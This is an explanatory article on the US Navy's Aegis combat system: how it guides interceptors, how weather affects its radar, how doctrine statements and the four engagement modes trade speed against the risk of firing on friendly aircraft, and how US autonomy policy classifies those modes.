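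The real calculation has to allow for a missile that accelerates and then slows down. *Overview of the Fire Control Loop Process for Aegis LEAP Intercept* (Landis, 2001) explains how Aegis did this for a planned test of the SM-3 against a ballistic missile. The computer looked up the interceptor's flight time in stored tables and compared it with the time the target needed to reach the chosen altitude. When the two matched, it prepared the interceptor and prompted an operator to launch. In that test the system would have about 280 seconds between the engagement order and the launch. A ship facing a sea-skimmer has only a few seconds for the same steps.

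Landis also writes that the weapons control system gets its order from Command and Decision but gets its aiming data directly from the radar's measurements, which it corrects for the ship's own motion. If these flows of information are also separate in air defense, misidentifying a target does not make the aim less accurate.

Before launch, the weapons control system sends the missile data through the launcher, including a common clock and coordinate system. In Landis's account of the SM-3, the missile then tests itself and returns a ready signal, which closes an electrical interlock and ignites the booster. SPY-1 points beams where the missile should appear. The missile's transponder replies, and from then on the radar tracks both the missile and its target.

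### Guiding the missile and sharing the illuminators

The older SM-1 homed on the reflection of an illuminator's beam from shortly after launch, so it tied up the illuminator for its entire flight. Witte and McDonald point out in *STANDARD Missile* that the missile also had to pick the target out from jamming and clutter just after launch, when this is most difficult because the target is far away and its reflection is weak.

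For most of its flight, the SM-2 doesn't need to detect the target. The ship's computer compares the positions of the missile and target, works out how the missile should turn and sends the command through SPY-1. The missile acknowledges the command, and its autopilot turns it into tail-fin movements, using an onboard instrument package that tracks which way the missile is pointing. Irzinski reports that tests with AMFAR during development showed the missile's receiver for this link was too easily disrupted by interference and small distortions in the signal, so the laboratory designed a better one.

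Radar commands alone can't reliably bring the missile close enough for its warhead to destroy the target. So at a set time before the intercept, the weapons control system assigns an illuminator, and the ship sends the missile the direction to search and the frequency to expect. The illuminator sends a narrow beam to the target and a broad one directly to the missile. The missile can measure how fast it is closing on the target by comparing the frequency of the reflection with that of the direct signal.

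It then steers by a rule called proportional navigation:

rate of turn = *N* × rate at which the direction to the target changes

where *N* is a fixed number. If the direction stays constant while the distance shrinks, the two are on a collision course and the missile flies straight on. If the direction drifts, the missile turns to stop the drift. This takes much less violent maneuvering than pointing at the target the whole way, because the missile aims ahead of it. When the two are close, a small radar in the missile detects the target and sets off the warhead.

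Using each illuminator for less time per missile lets a ship complete many more engagements. If a ship has three illuminators and each missile needs one for 30 seconds, the ship can complete six engagements a minute. If each missile needs one for only 8 seconds, the ship can complete 21, or seven per illuminator. These times are illustrative, and the ship also has to stagger its launches so that the missiles need the illuminators at different moments.

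A well-timed raid can take away much of this advantage. If six of the faster sea-skimmers, flying at 850 meters per second, come over the horizon together, a ship with a ten-second reaction time can intercept three of them about 7 kilometers away. The illuminators then need eight seconds for the other three, which by then have flown another 6.8 kilometers and are less than a kilometer from the ship.

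Missiles with their own radar transmitters, such as the SM-6 and the newer Evolved Sea Sparrow, need no illuminator. In The War Zone's *Everything You Ever Wanted To Know About The Navy's Ever-Evolving Aegis Combat System* (2021), Rich Calabrese, a director at Lockheed Martin, said that such missiles could let a ship have more missiles in flight. According to the article, a cruiser has four illuminators and a destroyer has three. Most Aegis ships now have three, because the fleet is nearly all destroyers.

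### Weather, clutter and the horizon

When the first Aegis ships began testing SPY-1 at sea, the distance at which the radar established a firm track on low-flying targets varied greatly and rarely matched the laboratory's predictions. Those predictions allowed for the curve of the Earth and the ordinary bending of radar waves in the air, so either the radar had faults or the model left out some other atmospheric effect.

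Engineers tested this during firing trials of the cruiser Vincennes in 1985. A helicopter measured the temperature and humidity of the air near the sea while the ship tracked test targets. When the engineers put these measurements into their model, the calculated distances agreed very well with the real ones. *Aegis Anti-Air Warfare Tactical Decision Aids* (Sylvester, Konstanzer and colleagues, 2001) compares 20 live-firing exercises. The longest tracking distance was three to four times the shortest, and the model reproduced the result in all ten cases with good weather data. O'Haver and colleagues, describing what appears to be the same set of exercises, say only that the distances varied by more than a factor of two. Neither article gives the distances in kilometers.

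The engineers made most of these calculations after the event, when it is easier to find agreement. A trial on the cruiser Port Royal in October 1994 was a better test, because the system displayed its predictions for three targets before the targets appeared. Those predictions were also accurate, so the weather seems to account for most of the variation.

If bad conditions halve the distance at which the radar detects the faster sea-skimmer, from 25 to 12.5 kilometers, the missile is 4 kilometers away when the ship fires ten seconds after detection. The interceptor then meets it less than 2 kilometers from the ship.

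The cause is refraction, the bending of waves as they pass through air of varying temperature and humidity. Sometimes the air bends radar waves upward, so a low missile stays hidden for longer. More often in coastal waters, a layer of air traps the waves near the surface and carries them far beyond the normal horizon, an effect called ducting. The radar may then detect a sea-skimmer at an unusually long distance, but it also picks up other distant objects near the surface.

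*Sensors*, a magazine issue from about 2009 by engineers at NAVSEA, the Navy command that develops ships and weapons, includes a recording from the cruiser Lake Erie in the Persian Gulf. Ducting had brought in echoes from hundreds of miles away, and the radar display showed the whole shoreline of the Gulf and land inside Iraq. Such echoes can hide a real target, and they can lead the computer to open false tracks, which take up time it needs for real ones.

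On an Aegis ship, the radar system controller therefore has to adjust the radar, despite Phillips's conclusion that the computer could handle such adjustments. Turning up the sensitivity gives earlier warning but also picks up more clutter, which adds to the computer's load. Turning it down keeps the load manageable but may let a missile get closer before the radar tracks it. Sylvester and colleagues write that without a way to estimate performance, the controller makes this choice "without knowing the impact on self-defense capability".

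The laboratory had built a tool that calculated how far away SPY-1 could track a given missile in the current weather, using sensors on the ship and small rockets that released instruments on the way down. Two cruisers, Anzio and Cape St. George, carried prototypes on four deployments between 1996 and 2001, and their crews wanted the system in future versions of Aegis. In *APL's Contributions to Aegis Programs*, Wilkinson (2001) expected almost every Navy ship to get it in some form. The Navy never paid to install the full system on the Aegis fleet, although O'Haver and colleagues say that it influenced a later aid for SPY-1 operators.

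Low-flying targets are difficult for the interceptor as well as the radar. Emch, in *Fleet Air Defense and Technology* (1990), reports that the laboratory studied at length the difficulty of homing on a small target just above the water. The Navy began improving the SM-2 against such targets in 1984 and tested the changes in 1988. In 2001, Wilkinson described further difficulties from missiles that weave as they approach, launchers on land, and terrain that hides an attacker until it is close.

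Some of the faults were in the radar itself. The SPY-1D(V), a version that filters coastal clutter better, went through long testing on land before the destroyer Pinckney took it to sea. The sea trials included more than 34 hours devoted to the radar and exposed many software problems that the testers on land had missed. Engineers kept finding and fixing more over the next two years. According to *Sensors*, when the destroyer Halsey finished its tests, the Navy rated the SPY radar "operationally effective" for the first time in the history of Aegis. The article argues for testing at sea by professional testers, but the rating still came strikingly late, after SPY-1 had been in service for more than twenty years.

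### SPY-6 and the newer software

The newest destroyers carry SPY-6, a different kind of phased array. In SPY-1, central transmitters generate the power, and much of it is lost on the way to the elements. SPY-6 has small transistor amplifiers spread across the antenna, so less power is lost and weak echoes are amplified before they travel through the ship's wiring. In a 2001 article in the laboratory's journal, Agrawal put the potential gain from such active arrays at "orders of magnitude".

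That does not translate directly into distance. A radar signal spreads out on its way to the target and again on its way back, so the echo weakens with the fourth power of the distance:

detection range ∝ (sensitivity)^(1/4)

A radar has to be 16 times as sensitive to detect the same object twice as far away, and 100 times the sensitivity gives about 3.2 times the range. The extra range helps against ballistic missiles and high-flying aircraft, but in normal atmospheric conditions a sea-skimming missile is still hidden until it crosses the horizon. SPY-6 can then distinguish the missile from the clutter sooner.

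SPY-6 also forms its receiving beams digitally. The receivers turn the echoes into numbers, and a computer can combine the same numbers in several ways to form several beams at once. In the earlier search budget, a radar that received in four directions at a time would need about 575 transmissions per face instead of 2,300. But it would have to spread each transmission over a wider area, which weakens the echoes and uses up some of the added sensitivity.

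The Navy developed SPY-6 for Flight III Arleigh Burke destroyers such as the Ted Stevens. The matching Aegis software is Baseline 10. A baseline is a numbered release of the Aegis computer programs, often with new computers to run them. The previous one, Baseline 9, let a ship defend against aircraft and ballistic missiles at the same time. Calabrese told The War Zone that before Baseline 9, crews generally had to switch between separate programs.

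Baseline 10 changes how the ship controls its radar. Under the plan Calabrese described in 2021, the combat system gives SPY-6 an objective and the radar's software works out how to meet it. Another new program divides the work among all the ship's sensors, so that SPY-6 doesn't have to spend time on a target that a smaller radar can follow well enough. Calabrese works for the company that writes the Aegis software, and a competitor, Raytheon, makes SPY-6. Calabrese said only one thing about the radar's performance, that it would give crews more space and more time to decide.

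Older ships can get much of this without a new radar. For decades, programmers wrote Aegis software for particular military computers and had to book time in a special laboratory to test it. In the 2000s they rewrote the radar program to run on commercial machines, including their own desktop computers. Lockheed Martin now builds the programs for different ships from one shared library and turns functions on or off to suit each ship's equipment. Calabrese expected destroyers with SPY-1 and those with SPY-6 to run the same functions eventually. A crew could then move between them and find familiar software, but the ship with SPY-1 might detect the same high-flying missile much later.

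## Doctrine statements and the engagement modes

A doctrine statement consists of a condition that the Aegis computers check against each track and an action that they take when a track meets it. Once a crew has activated a statement, the computers apply it literally, unlike military doctrine in the usual sense, which is written guidance that people interpret. *Army of None*, Scharre's 2018 book about autonomous weapons, describes the statements as essentially programs and as "almost infinitely customizable".

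### A condition and an action

The Navy does not publish the statements its ships use, so this one is invented:

> If a track is between bearings 010 and 090 from the ship, within 15 nautical miles, below 500 feet and approaching at more than 450 knots, and its identity is unknown or hostile, fire two Standard Missiles at it.

A track has to meet every part of the condition. Suppose that five tracks are on the screen.

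| What it really is | Bearing | Range (nautical miles) | Altitude (feet) | Closing speed (knots) | Identity in the computer | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Antiship missile | 045 | 13 | 20 | 580 | Unknown | Ship fires |
| Airliner | 050 | 14 | 24,000 | 460 | Unknown | Too high |
| Helicopter | 060 | 8 | 200 | 120 | Unknown | Too slow |
| Second antiship missile | 200 | 13 | 20 | 580 | Hostile | Outside the sector |
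| Friendly jet with a broken transponder | 040 | 13 | 400 | 500 | Unknown | Ship fires |

The computer does not have the information in the first column. It fires at the friendly jet for the same reason it fires at the first missile, and it leaves the second missile to the crew.

The crew could save the jet by raising the minimum speed to 550 knots, but the statement would then exclude any slower antiship missile. They could restrict it to hostile tracks, but then the ship would not fire at the first missile, which is about 80 seconds away at 580 knots, until someone had changed its identity from unknown to hostile.

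Doctrine statements can do more than fire missiles. According to the training text *Fire Control Systems*, operators also use them to control the programs that run the radar and the weapons control system. The companion page, *AN/SPY-1 Radar System*, lists other automatic functions managed through Command and Decision, including user-defined alerts and "weapon tight zones", where a crew normally may fire only at tracks it has identified as hostile.

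### Statements that identify tracks

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares Aegis with the Army's Patriot missile system and describes three kinds of doctrine statement that help the crew sort tracks but cannot fire anything.

- IFF doctrine automatically sends an identification query to tracks in a chosen area.
- Identification doctrine labels a track as friendly, unknown or hostile, for example, according to its position, course, speed and IFF reply.
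- Drop-track doctrine removes tracks that look false, such as echoes from weather.

A crew can use these alone or together. They save a lot of work in crowded airspace. Airliners fly at fairly predictable heights and speeds, so an identification statement can label most of them and leave the watchstanders to examine the rest. Drop-track doctrine is useful when the radar is picking up clutter, but an overly broad condition could remove a real target.

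The output of one statement can also become the input of another. Suppose an IFF statement queries everything within 40 nautical miles, an identification statement marks anything low and fast that does not answer as hostile, and a weapons statement fires at hostile tracks. If a friendly jet comes within range low and fast and does not answer, the computer will query it, label it hostile and fire at it without anyone having looked at it. Each statement might seem reasonable to an officer who reviewed it separately.

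People can follow the same rule as the computer and make the same mistake. *Combat systems and weapons department management* (Howard, 1991), a Navy manual that Kahn and colleagues quote, advised sending aircraft to investigate a contact that gave no IFF reply, in case the equipment was at fault. But if time was short, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". An officer following that advice would have labeled the jet as the computer did, though the officer could have asked an air controller first if there was time.

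Identification statements can be active in any engagement mode. In manual mode, a person may therefore carry out every step of the firing sequence against a target that a computer identified. The mode indicates who fires, but after a mistake an investigator would also need to know how the target was identified.

### The four engagement modes

Manual mode needs no weapons doctrine. In the other three modes, a doctrine statement the captain has authorized determines which tracks the computer acts on. Scharre describes all four modes based on a visit to the Navy's Aegis training center in Dahlgren, Virginia.

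In manual mode, a person selects the track and the crew works through the steps of a firing solution, the information the ship needs to launch at that target. Someone then orders the shot and someone presses the button. The computers still calculate the intercept point and steer the missile. The crew can stop the engagement before launch by not taking the next step.

In **Semi-Auto** mode, Command and Decision generates part of the firing solution itself when a track meets the condition. Scharre does not specify which part. A person still makes the final decision and can stop the engagement by choosing not to fire.

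**Auto SM.** "SM" stands for Standard Missile. In this mode, the computer carries the engagement further than in Semi-Auto, to the point where the weapon is ready. Despite the mode's name, the missile launches only if a person presses the fire button.

**Auto-Special** is the only mode in which the ship fires if no one acts. The computer completes the engagement and fires, but a person can cancel the engagement, disable the weapons or destroy the missile in flight if they act in time.

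In the first three modes, a distracted or overloaded operator may therefore miss something and let an enemy missile through. In Auto-Special, the ship engages that missile even if nobody has noticed it, but the same lapse may let the ship shoot down a friendly aircraft.

There is also reason to doubt how much a person decides in Auto SM. Kahn and colleagues discuss automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system, and their main military example is Patriot. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot at friendly aircraft and killed three people. In some of the incidents, the system was in a semiautomatic mode, and an operator confirmed an engagement against a track that the system had misidentified. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who led an Army study of the accidents, concluded that a semiautomatic system with a poorly trained crew is "de facto a fully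 automated system".

Requiring someone to press a button guarantees a pause and a chance for somebody to object, but the person pressing it may have no information the computer lacks. An operator who sees only a hostile symbol and a prompt to fire has little basis for refusing. If an air controller has just told the operator that a jet is returning with a broken transponder, the operator has a very good reason to refuse.

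Captain Pete Galluch, who commanded the training center when Scharre visited, argued that even Auto-Special preserves human control. He said the aim was always to have "a conscious decision to fire a weapon". On this view, the ship's captain decides in advance to shoot at anything that meets certain conditions, and the computer carries out that decision.

This description is fair when the target is the kind the captain had in mind. It is less convincing for the friendly jet in the example, because the captain decided to shoot at low, fast, unidentified tracks but would never have decided to shoot at that aircraft. Auto-Special preserves the captain's responsibility for the shot and much of the captain's intent, but not a human judgment about the particular object.

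### Several modes at once

A crew can have statements for several of these modes active at the same time, although people often speak of a ship as being "in" one of them. Scharre's example is using Auto SM against aircraft and Auto-Special against cruise missiles, which may leave less time to react. "You can mix and match," Galluch said. The crew can activate statements individually or as a package with a single button.

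The computer cannot reliably identify a track as a cruise missile, so a crew that wants to treat missiles and aircraft differently has to write conditions that separate them, usually by height and speed.

Suppose a second invented statement applies Auto SM to unknown tracks between 500 and 30,000 feet, in the same sector and at any speed. An unidentified jet at 6,000 feet meets its conditions, so a person has to press the button to fire. If the jet then dives to 400 feet and accelerates to 500 knots, it no longer meets those conditions but does meet those of the Auto-Special statement. The ship now fires unless someone stops it, even though nobody in the combat information center has changed a setting.

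Two statements may also cover the same track but call for different actions. Galluch told Scharre that crews test how their statements overlap and what their combined effect will be.

### The Fire Inhibit Switch

Whatever the doctrine statements specify, the ship's weapons can't fire unless a key is inserted and turned in a hardware switch called the Fire Inhibit Switch. When the tactical action officer inserts the key, a red light comes on. Turning the key to the right changes the light to green and makes the weapons live. If the light is red or the key is out, Galluch explained, no voltage can be applied to fire the weapons.

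The switch protects against errors that careful wording of the doctrine statements can't prevent. If a programmer has made a mistake, or an operator has activated the wrong statement, the computer may order a launch that nobody intended, but the order has no effect while the key is on red.

This also lets the crew test its doctrine statements without launching anything. When a ship arrives in a region, the crew activates its weapons doctrine with the switch on red and checks whether anything nearby, such as a passing airliner, would cause it to fire.

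But the switch applies to all the ship's weapons, so an officer who turns it to red to save a friendly jet also disarms the ship against a missile flying beside the jet. The switch also cannot recall an interceptor that has already launched. If there is time, an officer who recognizes a single mistaken target would do better to cancel that engagement and leave the others running.

### The demonstration at Dahlgren

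Galluch had a team of qualified sailors demonstrate each mode for Scharre in a simulator, at the consoles they would use on a ship. Galluch played the captain. The Navy did not let Scharre record the exact commands, but it let him describe what happened.

They began in manual mode. A simulated track appeared and Galluch ordered the team to target it. Three sailors worked on the firing solution and reported as they completed each step. Galluch then had the tactical action officer turn the key to green and gave the order to fire. Scharre timed the whole sequence on a watch at well under a minute.

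In Semi-Auto, the computer did part of the work, which cut the time by more than half. The team then fired in Auto SM, but Scharre doesn't say how long that took.

For Auto-Special, the sailors activated the doctrine with the key still on red. A track appeared, Galluch ordered the key turned to green, and the missiles launched within what Scharre calls "only a handful of heartbeats". The tactical action officer immediately turned the key back to red.

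These differences matter greatly against the two sea-skimming missiles in the earlier calculation, which come over the horizon 25 kilometers away at 300 and 850 meters per second. The times in this table are assumptions that fit Scharre's descriptions, and the interceptor again averages 680 meters per second.

| Mode | Assumed time from detection to launch | Where the interceptor meets the slower missile | Where it meets the faster missile |
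| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manual | 45 seconds | 8 kilometers from the ship | Nowhere; the missile hits after about 30 seconds |
| Semi-Auto | 20 seconds | 13 kilometers | Less than 4 kilometers |
| Auto-Special | 5 seconds | 16 kilometers | 9 kilometers |

A good crew can therefore stop a single slower missile in manual mode. Against the faster missile, manual mode is useless and Semi-Auto leaves almost no margin. Only Auto-Special intercepts it far enough away to leave much time for a second attempt.

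Real engagements would probably take longer, because the sailors at Dahlgren were expecting each target and knew they were supposed to shoot at it, so they did not have to work out whether the track was a returning fighter. Scharre's impression of speed in Auto-Special also leaves out the time the radar needs to detect and confirm a target, because the track was already on the screen when the order came to turn the key.

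The larger limitation is that the team faced one track at a time, so the demonstration did not test the situation for which the Navy originally wanted automation. If a crew in Semi-Auto could complete only one engagement every 20 seconds, it would fire at three of the slower missiles in the first minute. By the time it fired at a fourth, that missile would be a kilometer away. A real crew could do better by overlapping some of the steps.

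Scharre was struck by how closely the sailors guarded the key, and concluded that they did not trust the automation. Scharre had expected them to lean back and watch, and writes, "I felt cheated." The sailors were cautious, but Auto-Special also looked more closely controlled than it would be in a raid, because with only one target, turning the key amounted to approving one engagement. If 20 missiles were approaching, the officer would have to leave the key on green, and that single turn would let the computer fire at every track that met the conditions.

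For the last shot, Galluch let the computer fire in Auto-Special and then ordered the team to abort. A sailor pressed a button, and a few seconds later the simulated missile disappeared from the radar, destroyed in flight.

How useful this is depends on how soon someone notices a mistake. In the invented example, the friendly jet is 13 nautical miles (24 kilometers) away and approaching at 500 knots. An interceptor launched at that moment reaches it in about 26 seconds. The command takes a few seconds to work, so the crew has about 20 seconds to discover that the target is friendly. That is enough time if the pilot is shouting on the radio and the right person hears it, but probably not if someone has to start checking the identity from scratch.

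### Published lists that disagree

Kahn and colleagues' list of Aegis functions differs from Scharre's. It runs from manual identification through the three kinds of identification doctrine to Auto SM and Auto-Special, and does not include Semi-Auto. The lists differ mostly because theirs covers identification as well as firing, while Scharre's four settings cover only engagements.

The missing Semi-Auto mode is harder to explain. Kahn and colleagues drew on Howard's manual and a 2003 student thesis, and Scharre visited Dahlgren more than a decade later. The Navy may have added the mode during that time, or the older documents may have left it out. Scharre's list is probably the better guide to ships now in service, since it comes from the officer then in charge of training Aegis crews.

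The two accounts also differ slightly on Auto SM. Kahn and colleagues write that the system picks out threatening targets and notifies people to engage them manually, while Scharre writes that the computer also does much of the engagement. Both say that a person must act before anything launches. The modes' names do not reliably show whether this is required. For example, Kahn and colleagues pair Auto SM with the Patriot mode called "semiautomatic".

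A third list, widely circulated in writing about military robots, appears to come from P. W. Singer's 2009 book *Wired for War*. Singer also gives four modes, but they are semi-automatic, automatic special, automatic and casualty. He describes automatic special as a mode in which people set priorities and the computer decides how to carry them out. In casualty, which he describes as the most independent mode, the system does whatever it calculates will best keep the ship from being hit.

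"Casualty" is a strange name for that. The Navy routinely uses the word for equipment that has failed, though in ordinary English it suggests a ship whose crew is dead or wounded, with the computer fighting on alone. A ship with a broken radar sends a casualty report even if nobody is hurt. The U.S. Navy's (2022) occupational standards for gunner's mates, the sailors who maintain its launchers and guns, include monitoring "weapons casualty evolutions", a phrase that most naturally refers to procedures for a weapon that has malfunctioned.

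In this sense, a casualty mode would be a way of operating with part of the system broken. Navy documents treat that separately from how much a crew automates. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a specification for manuals on a ship's combat system, requires them to explain how people enter doctrine by hand "to adjust and select automated system reactions". It puts "reduced capability conditions" in a separate section.

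Singer's order is also hard to reconcile with the lists by Scharre and by Kahn and colleagues. Singer puts automatic special below automatic, whereas the other two lists have Auto-Special at the top. If the computer in Auto-Special already fires without anyone's approval, it is unclear what a mode above it would add.

The most likely explanation is that someone read a list of operating conditions, one of them for failed equipment, as a scale of increasing independence. Early Aegis ships may have had a fallback that fired automatically if Command and Decision failed, which could account for Singer's description. That would be a real casualty mode, but it would be a response to damage. There is no good evidence that "casualty" was ever a fourth level of automation that a captain could select.

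### How US policy classes the modes

Defense Department Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, sets out US policy on autonomy in weapons. Scharre led the group that drafted the original. The directive distinguishes weapons mainly by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that a person has selected. An autonomous weapon, once someone activates it, can select and engage targets without further human action.

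Work (2021), in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*, explains the difference as one of order. With a semi-autonomous weapon, a person chooses the target and then activates the weapon. With an autonomous one, a person activates the weapon and the weapon then finds its target. Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, puts Aegis in a subgroup of autonomous weapons that people supervise and can override, because it has an automatic mode for large raids. That classification covers the whole system. Applying the same test to each mode gives a more precise result:

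- Manual and Semi-Auto are semi-autonomous at most, because a person selects the target. Guiding the missile automatically after launch does not change this.
- Auto SM is also semi-autonomous. The policy lets a computer find targets, rank them and bring them to an operator's attention, provided that the operator decides which ones to engage.
- Auto-Special is autonomous, in the subgroup that the 2012 directive called "human-supervised" and the 2023 revision calls "operator-supervised".

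Auto SM's classification as semi-autonomous depends on the operator actually making a choice. If the operator approves whatever the computer proposes, as some Patriot operators did, the weapon is close to autonomous in practice.

Senior officials must normally review an autonomous weapon before the military develops it and again before it enters service. Auto-Special can avoid these reviews because the directive exempts supervised systems that defend crewed ships and bases against saturation attacks, or attacks that leave very little time to respond. The revised version limits this exemption to engaging "materiel targets", meaning objects rather than people. A doctrine statement that covers only cruise missiles clearly qualifies, but one that also covered crewed aircraft would be harder to fit under that wording.

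The directive also requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". CNAS (2023), a Washington research institute, notes in its commentary on the revised text that this language did not change. Work points out that, for weapons in general, the directive does not require a person to approve every shot, or even to watch and be able to intervene, though some readers interpret it that way. For Aegis, this leaves the choice between Auto SM and Auto-Special against a particular threat largely to the Navy and the ship's captain.

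## How a captain chooses the level of automation

A captain mostly decides the level of automation before the ship leaves port. The crew writes its doctrine statements months ahead, so in combat someone only has to decide whether to switch them on.

### From the review board to the watch

The process starts with a doctrine review board of the officers and senior enlisted sailors who work on Aegis aboard the ship. Galluch told Scharre that the board considers the expected missions, intelligence assessments and conditions in the region, then recommends a set of doctrine statements for the captain to approve. A destroyer bound for the western Pacific may have different statements from one bound for the Persian Gulf, because it has to prepare for Chinese missiles instead of Iranian ones.

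Montgomery (2019), in *Trust in the Machine*, describes the same work from a naval officer's point of view. The crew obtains the characteristics of likely threats and writes general statements and statements for particular threats, which also give the radar sectors to concentrate on. The crew should revise the statements whenever the ship moves to a new region. If intelligence lists an unusually slow antiship missile, for example, the crew may have to lower the minimum speed in a statement and accept that the statement will match more friendly jets.

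Once the crew has tested the doctrine statements in the operating area with the Fire Inhibit Switch on red, only the captain may activate weapons doctrine. The captain can delegate this authority to the tactical action officer, but only in written orders.

Slides from a 1990s course for future captains at the Navy's Surface Warfare Officers School show what a captain's battle orders covered. Captains were to decide how much latitude the tactical action officer would have in releasing weapons, according to *Battle Orders*, which also recommends pre-planned responses (actions agreed in advance) for a ship that has to go quickly from peaceful surroundings to combat. According to *Fighting Notebook*, captains were to keep a summary of the rules of engagement and timelines for each threat with these orders. Outside inspectors worked from a checklist and group commanders did not always read the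 orders, so *Battle Orders* makes the ship's own watch teams mainly responsible for reviewing them.

A captain in a carrier group has limited freedom to choose the level of automation. According to Enos's *Person or Platform* (2016), one officer, usually the captain of a cruiser, commands air and missile defense for the whole group. That officer's usual responsibilities include pre-planned responses, the criteria for identifying contacts and the authority to release weapons. A destroyer captain may therefore approve a doctrine statement for firing at hostile tracks while an officer on another ship decides which tracks count as hostile.

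### Sailing with weapons doctrine off

Crews typically sort their doctrine statements into two groups. Non-saturation doctrine is for when operators have time to examine each possible threat. Saturation doctrine, which is where Auto-Special belongs, is for a raid that could overwhelm them. Galluch would have these statements ready to activate with one button.

Most of the time, neither group is active. Galluch said a captain never sails with weapons doctrine on unless expecting a fight, and that he was "very comfortable" going months in the Gulf without it, provided it was tested and ready. A crew can activate prepared statements in seconds, so leaving them off slows the response only a little and removes the risk that the computer will fire at something unexpected during months without a threat.

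Older Navy rules required further steps before a launch. *Weapon Systems Postures Purpose*, from the same course, traces them to a 1992 exercise in which the crew of the carrier Saratoga mistakenly fired two missiles at a Turkish destroyer. The rules set three levels of readiness, called postures. In *Weapon Posture 2*, for routine deployments, authorized sailors held the firing devices separately from the weapons, and getting ready could take several minutes. In *Weapon Posture 1*, the devices were in place and the captain could allow automatic engagement, though operators still had to take some action before anything could fire.

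Several minutes is too long when a sea-skimming missile can reach the ship from the horizon in 84 seconds. A ship in the routine posture could not have fired at it in time, whatever the engagement mode. In *Weapon Postures & ROE*, the instructors acknowledged that the postures "may impede ability to defend own ship" and made the captain responsible for raising readiness when necessary. According to *Battle Group Operations*, battle groups in the Middle East kept their air defenses in the readier posture and their antisubmarine weapons in the routine one. Even with the posture rules in place, the instructors counted more than 15 major weapons accidents or incidents across the fleet.

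### What a ship can do in 84 seconds

The choice of mode matters most when several missiles arrive together. Suppose that a group of the slower sea-skimmers, flying at 300 meters per second, comes over the horizon 25 kilometers away. If the crew handles them one at a time, the number of shots before they arrive is

shots = 84 seconds ÷ seconds per threat, rounded down

The times in this table are round figures, slightly more cautious than those in the earlier comparison of modes.

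| Mode | Seconds per threat | Shots before the missiles arrive | Shots that meet a missile at least 3 kilometers away |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manual | 50 | 1 | 1 |
| Semi-Auto | 25 | 3 | 2 |
| Auto-Special | 5 | 16 | 13 |

The third column leaves out the interceptor's flight time. The sixteenth interceptor in Auto-Special would leave the ship when its target was only a kilometer away. The last column includes flight time, with the interceptor again averaging 680 meters per second. Both columns are calculated for one interceptor per target, with no misses.

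They also leave out parallel work, which would help a manual crew most. If three sailors each take about 17 seconds to do one step, and each starts on the next track after passing one along, the first shot leaves after 50 seconds and the second after 67. The crew then gets two useful shots instead of one, since a third would leave just as the missiles hit.

The same calculation gives the number of shots a ship loses by keeping saturation doctrine switched off. If the officer in charge needs 20 seconds to recognize the raid and press the button, 64 seconds remain. Auto-Special can then fire 12 times instead of 16, which is still four times as many shots as Semi-Auto can fire in the full 84 seconds. But missiles flying at 850 meters per second arrive in just under 30 seconds, so the same delay leaves time for one shot instead of five.

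Montgomery begins with a fictional attack of this kind. The destroyer Nitze is sailing past a Chinese-held reef with Aegis set to require an operator's permission to fire. By the time the crew sounds the alarm, missiles flying at three times the speed of sound are less than five seconds away. At that speed, a missile would cover 25 kilometers in about 25 seconds, so a crew that spent 20 seconds deciding would be too late.

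### Firing late and firing wrongly

A captain who activates Auto-Special accepts more risk of shooting at the wrong target in return for less risk of shooting too late. This is worthwhile if

*p* × *a* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *b* × *W*

where *p* is the probability that a track meeting the conditions is an attacker. If people make the decision, *a* is the probability that they fire too late at an attacker, and *b* is the probability that they recognize a harmless track and hold fire. *L* is the harm from a late shot and *W* is the harm from a wrong one. Captains do not calculate this on watch, and the formula leaves out the chance that someone stops a mistaken automatic shot. But it shows how each circumstance shifts the balance.

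Suppose both mistakes are equally harmful. An alert crew with one track to examine might fire too late at 10 percent of attackers and recognize 90 percent of harmless tracks. Auto-Special is then worth using only if *p* is above 90 percent. An overloaded crew might fire too late at 60 percent of attackers and recognize only 30 percent of harmless tracks, which lowers the threshold to 33 percent. These percentages are invented, but overload does weaken the case for a human decision, because it makes a crew both slower and worse at catching mistakes.

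Galluch gave the example of a watch of ten or twelve people who are directing fighters, fending off patrol boats and launching a helicopter when cruise missiles approach from several directions. "You can miss things coming in," he said. He wanted a person involved as much as possible, but thought manual control worked well only against one or two threats.

Fatigue has a similar effect. Babick points out in *What a Destroyer XO Should Demand from Onboard AI in 2027* that destroyer watchstanders often work six hours on and six off for weeks. A tired crew has more reason to let the computer fire, but is also less likely to notice when the computer is about to fire at friendly forces.

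Heavy air traffic favors less automation because it lowers *p*. Montgomery cites a Pentagon panel's figures for the first 30 days of the 2003 Iraq war, when Patriot crews engaged ballistic missiles nine times while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The panel put the ratio of friends to enemies at 4,000 to 1. Suppose a doctrine statement matches every attacker and only one friendly flight in 1,000. At that ratio, it matches four friends for every attacker, so *p* is 20 percent, too low for Auto-Special even with the overloaded crew. If it matches one friendly flight in 10,000, *p* is 71 percent. The ratio of friends to enemies would be much lower during a raid than over a whole month, which is another reason to leave saturation doctrine off until a raid begins.

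Rules of engagement reflect how much harm a government expects from a wrong shot. Montgomery writes that the Navy's approach in the Middle East from 2008 to 2011 was known as "disciplined restraint", and that Iranian speedboats often made threatening runs at American ships without being fired on. Near a disputed reef in the South China Sea, an accidental launch could look like an attack on China. If a wrong shot is ten times as harmful as a late one, the threshold for the overloaded crew rises from 33 percent to 83 percent.

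Montgomery thinks that the Navy is too restrained, and that relying on a person to make up for the system's errors becomes more dangerous as missiles get faster. The timing calculations support this for supersonic missiles. They support it less for slower ones, because a prepared crew still has time to wait before activating Auto-Special.

### Whose judgment the rules contain

Scharre argues that Aegis and Patriot reflect different ideas of what automation is for. Aegis crews write rules that carry out their captain's intent. Patriot crews in 2003 had a handful of modes, whose rules designers and testers had written years before. The crews might not have known the reasons for those rules.

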